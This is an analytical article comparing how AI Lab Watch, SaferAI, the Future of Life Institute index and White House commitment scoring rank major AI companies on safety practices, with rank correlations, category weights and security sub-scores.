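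Graders will still have little to use if the results stay confidential. Companies could publish the scope, dates, assurance level, number of tests and number of exceptions without revealing how to get past their defences. They could also let the auditor confirm these facts to graders. If a company redacted even the auditor's overall conclusion, a grader could fairly give it credit for undergoing an audit but none for passing.

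## Where the ratings diverge and why

Graders rank the companies differently even though they work from much the same public documents. Audits may eventually give them a common set of checked facts. July 2025 is the best month for comparing the scorecards, because three of the four had current scores then. The fourth, which scores companies on the White House commitments, had stopped counting evidence at the end of 2024, and xAI never signed those commitments.

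The table compares AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) index, with each company's place among these five.

| Company | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | FLI index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% (2nd) | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) |
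| xAI | 3% (5th) | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) |

The scorecards use different scales, so Anthropic's 35 percent from SaferAI is not a better result than its 27 percent on AI Lab Watch. The gaps between companies also vary by scorecard. xAI scores about half as high as Anthropic from SaferAI and on the FLI index, but only a ninth as high on AI Lab Watch. The companies' rankings are easier to compare across scorecards.

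### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's places on two scorecards, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Anthropic comes first on both AI Lab Watch and the FLI index, and the other four companies each differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Between SaferAI and either of the other two scorecards, Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

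With only five companies, even correlations this high prove little. Two people who ranked the companies at random would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine, because 14 of the 120 possible rankings correlate that well with any given ranking. They would reach at least 0.8 about one time in 15.

Small differences in scores also greatly affect how closely the scorecards agree. SaferAI scored Meta two percentage points above DeepMind. If it had scored DeepMind higher instead, its correlation with each of the other two scorecards would have been 0.9.

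The five companies form ten pairs, and all three scorecards agree on which company is better in seven of them. On each of the other three pairs, one scorecard differs from the other two:

- Only AI Lab Watch puts DeepMind above OpenAI.
- Only SaferAI puts Meta above DeepMind.
- Only the FLI index puts xAI above Meta.

### Promises or practice

Stelling and colleagues explain in their paper that SaferAI ranks Meta above DeepMind because it grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Meta's framework has more detail on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. In the paper, Meta scored 41 percent for risk modelling and DeepMind scored 13 percent. Risk modelling is worth a tenth of the total, so the difference gave Meta 2.8 points, which is more than its whole lead over DeepMind. DeepMind also lost points for discretionary wording, such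 as that it may update its safeguards if it considers this necessary.

SaferAI gave DeepMind no credit for its published safety research, while AI Lab Watch gave the company 56 percent for boosting safety research, twice Meta's score.

SaferAI's earlier ratings suggest that this choice matters. In October 2024, when SaferAI still counted research papers and other publications, it gave DeepMind twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. It also rated DeepMind above OpenAI, so it then agreed with AI Lab Watch on both disputed pairs that involve DeepMind. But the change in what SaferAI counted can't explain the whole reversal, because Meta published a new framework in February 2025 and DeepMind weakened its existing one.

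The research category also helps explain why AI Lab Watch scores DeepMind above OpenAI. DeepMind gains 2.7 weighted points over OpenAI in research and another 1.6 in planning. OpenAI's higher scores in risk assessment and information sharing offset about 2.3 points of that lead.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered research too, but they also graded subjects on which OpenAI did better than DeepMind. In July 2025 they gave OpenAI a C for its safety framework and DeepMind a D+. The institute also noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. None of AI Lab Watch's seven categories is specifically about whistleblowing.

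### Weights

Meta and xAI have the same scores in five of AI Lab Watch's seven categories. Each gets 1 percent for risk assessment, 2 percent for preventing scheming, and zero in three others. Meta gets 28 percent for safety research and nothing for sharing information about risks, while xAI gets 28 percent for sharing information and nothing for research.

If all seven categories counted equally, the two companies would tie at 4.4 percent. Meta scores higher only because Stein-Perlman weighted research at 14 percent and information sharing at 8 percent.

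FLI's July 2025 panel agreed with Stein-Perlman that xAI shared more information than Meta, grading it C+ against Meta's D, but the two raters gave this different weight. FLI weights its six domains equally, and xAI's leads in information sharing and governance (C- against D-) outweighed Meta's better grade for risk assessment.

### The date of the evidence

Scores from the same month can be based on different evidence. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 24 June 2025, and its reviewers finished on 9 July. It warned that the grades did not reflect Grok 4, which xAI released that month without the safety document it had promised.

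That omission could have decided fourth place. xAI was 0.17 points ahead of Meta, and losing one full grade in a single domain would have lowered its overall score by a sixth of a point, almost exactly the size of its lead. A panel that met a few weeks later might have put Meta ahead, as the other two scorecards did.

### Comparing only the security scores

Security contributes little to any of the overall scores, so the overall rankings could agree even if the graders disagreed completely about security. The next table compares the three scorecards that grade security separately and adds Microsoft, which all three cover. SaferAI's figures are from its later paper and show how many of the 6.1 points available for containment each company earned.

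| Company | AI Lab Watch: extreme security | White House scoring: weight security | SaferAI: containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 1 of 3 | 2.2 of 6.1 |
| Anthropic | 3% | 2 of 3 | 2.3 of 6.1 |
| OpenAI | 0% | 2 of 3 | 1.8 of 6.1 |
| Microsoft | 0% | 2 of 3 | 2.6 of 6.1 |
| Meta | 0% | 0 of 3 | 1.1 of 6.1 |
| xAI | 0% | Not covered | 0.2 of 6.1 |

DeepMind leads on AI Lab Watch, Microsoft leads at SaferAI, and three companies share first place in the White House scoring. The AI Lab Watch and SaferAI security rankings have a correlation of 0.78 without Microsoft, about as high as for the overall scores, but only 0.37 with it. Because the correlation depends so heavily on one company, it is poor evidence that the two scorecards agree on security. (Both figures give tied companies the average of the places they share.)

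Microsoft's ratings differ mainly because the graders assumed different attackers. Unlike Stein-Perlman, neither SaferAI nor the White House scorers required Microsoft to prepare for attacks by a leading intelligence agency. SaferAI also gave the company credit for tying specific security measures to its models' capabilities.

DeepMind's results are mixed because it does well when graders look for a stated goal and worse when they look for specific controls. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of the twelve companies for its security thresholds but put it behind Anthropic and OpenAI for its security measures. The White House scorers wanted evidence of controls, and DeepMind's parent company, Google, earned only the point for limiting access.

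Reviewers also disagree about whether DeepMind's security goals are high enough. FLI's 2026 reviewers praised how DeepMind matches security levels to dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman had judged DeepMind's SL2 target too weak for the models it already had.

The two judgements differ partly because DeepMind raised the target to SL2+ after Stein-Perlman's critique. They are also compatible, because a plan can match every danger to a security level and still set the levels too low. The reviewers praised the plan's structure, while Stein-Perlman asked whether the plan would stop the likely attackers.

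### When companies publish nothing

A company that publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights loses points in the White House scoring but not on the FLI index, which doesn't cover weight protection.

SaferAI gives a company zero on a criterion if the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, but it leaves out companies that have no framework. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

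Cohere therefore ranks last with SaferAI, at 8 percent, although it kept its promise to publish a framework. If SaferAI had given the six missing companies zeros, Cohere would have ranked twelfth of 18, and the median score would have fallen from 18 to 13.5 percent. FLI's 2026 panel graded two of the six on their frameworks, giving Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-.

SaferAI's choice is reasonable for a study of what frameworks contain, but it can mislead someone choosing between companies, who might prefer Mistral to Cohere because Mistral has no bad score.

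### Fixed rules or expert judgement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI assess safety frameworks under the same four headings, but they can still disagree about which framework is better. The revised paper by Stelling and colleagues gives Meta 21 percent and DeepMind 20 percent. FLI's December 2025 edition gave DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a full grade lower.

SaferAI adds up 65 scores using fixed weights, while FLI's reviewers decide how much each subject should count. For example, SaferAI gave Meta 25 percent for its coverage of different kinds of risk and DeepMind 75 percent, but this criterion is worth only 5 percent of the total, so the difference put Meta only 2.5 points behind. Meta's lead in risk modelling was enough to make up for this.

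Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could give the same weakness much more weight. FLI's 2026 edition reports that they praised Meta's threat modelling, which SaferAI had also rewarded, but considered Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, a severe danger they thought the company had neglected.

With fixed rules, a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the result. Expert reviewers can recognise when a gap is serious enough to undermine everything else, but FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a particular gap mattered to each reviewer.

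### Why agreement is weak evidence

All three scorecards put Anthropic first in July 2025. This looks like three independent judgements, but the scorecards share sources:

- The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also gave it the underlying evidence.
- It uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as part of its evidence on existential safety.
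- Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their statement that Grok 4 exceeded limits on cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those limits out of the final version.

This borrowing probably doesn't explain most of the agreement. Without FLI's July 2025 grades for safety frameworks and existential safety, the other four domain grades average 3.1 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.0 for DeepMind, 1.3 for xAI and 1.0 for Meta. The order stays the same, so the correlations with the other two scorecards would not change.

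A more serious problem is that all the graders read the same company documents. The White House scorers gave Anthropic credit for an insider-threat programme, and SaferAI's scorers cited its insider-threat programmes as an example of containment. Both relied on versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic had exaggerated in that policy, both scorecards would have been wrong in the same way. The two scorecards together are therefore hardly better evidence that Anthropic's programme works than either one alone.

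Companies that publish more may also rank higher on every scorecard without having better controls. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI Lab Watch's highest score for sharing information about risks and an A- for information sharing from FLI. Anthropic may well be the most careful of the five companies, but its three first places could also result from publishing more that graders can credit.

Agreement between scorecards would be stronger evidence if graders used different sources. For example, if one grader used audit results and another used interviews with former employees, a misleading policy would be less likely to affect both ratings.

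### The newest grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published two more editions since July 2025, and SaferAI has revised its paper. FLI says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, but the SaferAI scores in this table come from the revised paper, which grades older frameworks, including Anthropic's May 2025 policy.

| Company | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI, revised paper |
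|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |

FLI's July 2026 ranking of these companies has a correlation of 0.9 with SaferAI's, up from 0.7 a year earlier. It rose because Meta overtook xAI on the FLI index, which removed one of the three disagreements.

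xAI lost ground in the two domains that had put it ahead of Meta. Its grade for information sharing fell from a C+ to a D, and its grade for governance fell from a C- to an F. Meta's governance grade rose from a D- to a D+. Changes to the index may have contributed. Three of the seven reviewers in 2026 were not on the July 2025 panel, and the Future of Life Institute had increased the number of indicators from 33 to 37.

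FLI and SaferAI still disagree about whether Meta or DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead, while the FLI index puts DeepMind 0.69 points ahead. But FLI's panel now sees much less difference between the two companies' frameworks, giving DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. DeepMind's overall lead on the FLI index comes mainly from subjects SaferAI doesn't grade, such as the tests companies run on their models, their safety record and how openly they share information.

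Both scorecards that are still active rate OpenAI above DeepMind, although OpenAI's lead on the FLI index has narrowed from 0.34 points to 0.27. Only AI Lab Watch's old scores rank the two companies differently.

The newer grades do not settle whether DeepMind or Anthropic has better security. SaferAI's revised paper rates DeepMind higher on goals and Anthropic higher on measures, and FLI's 2026 panel did not grade how well either company protects its weights.
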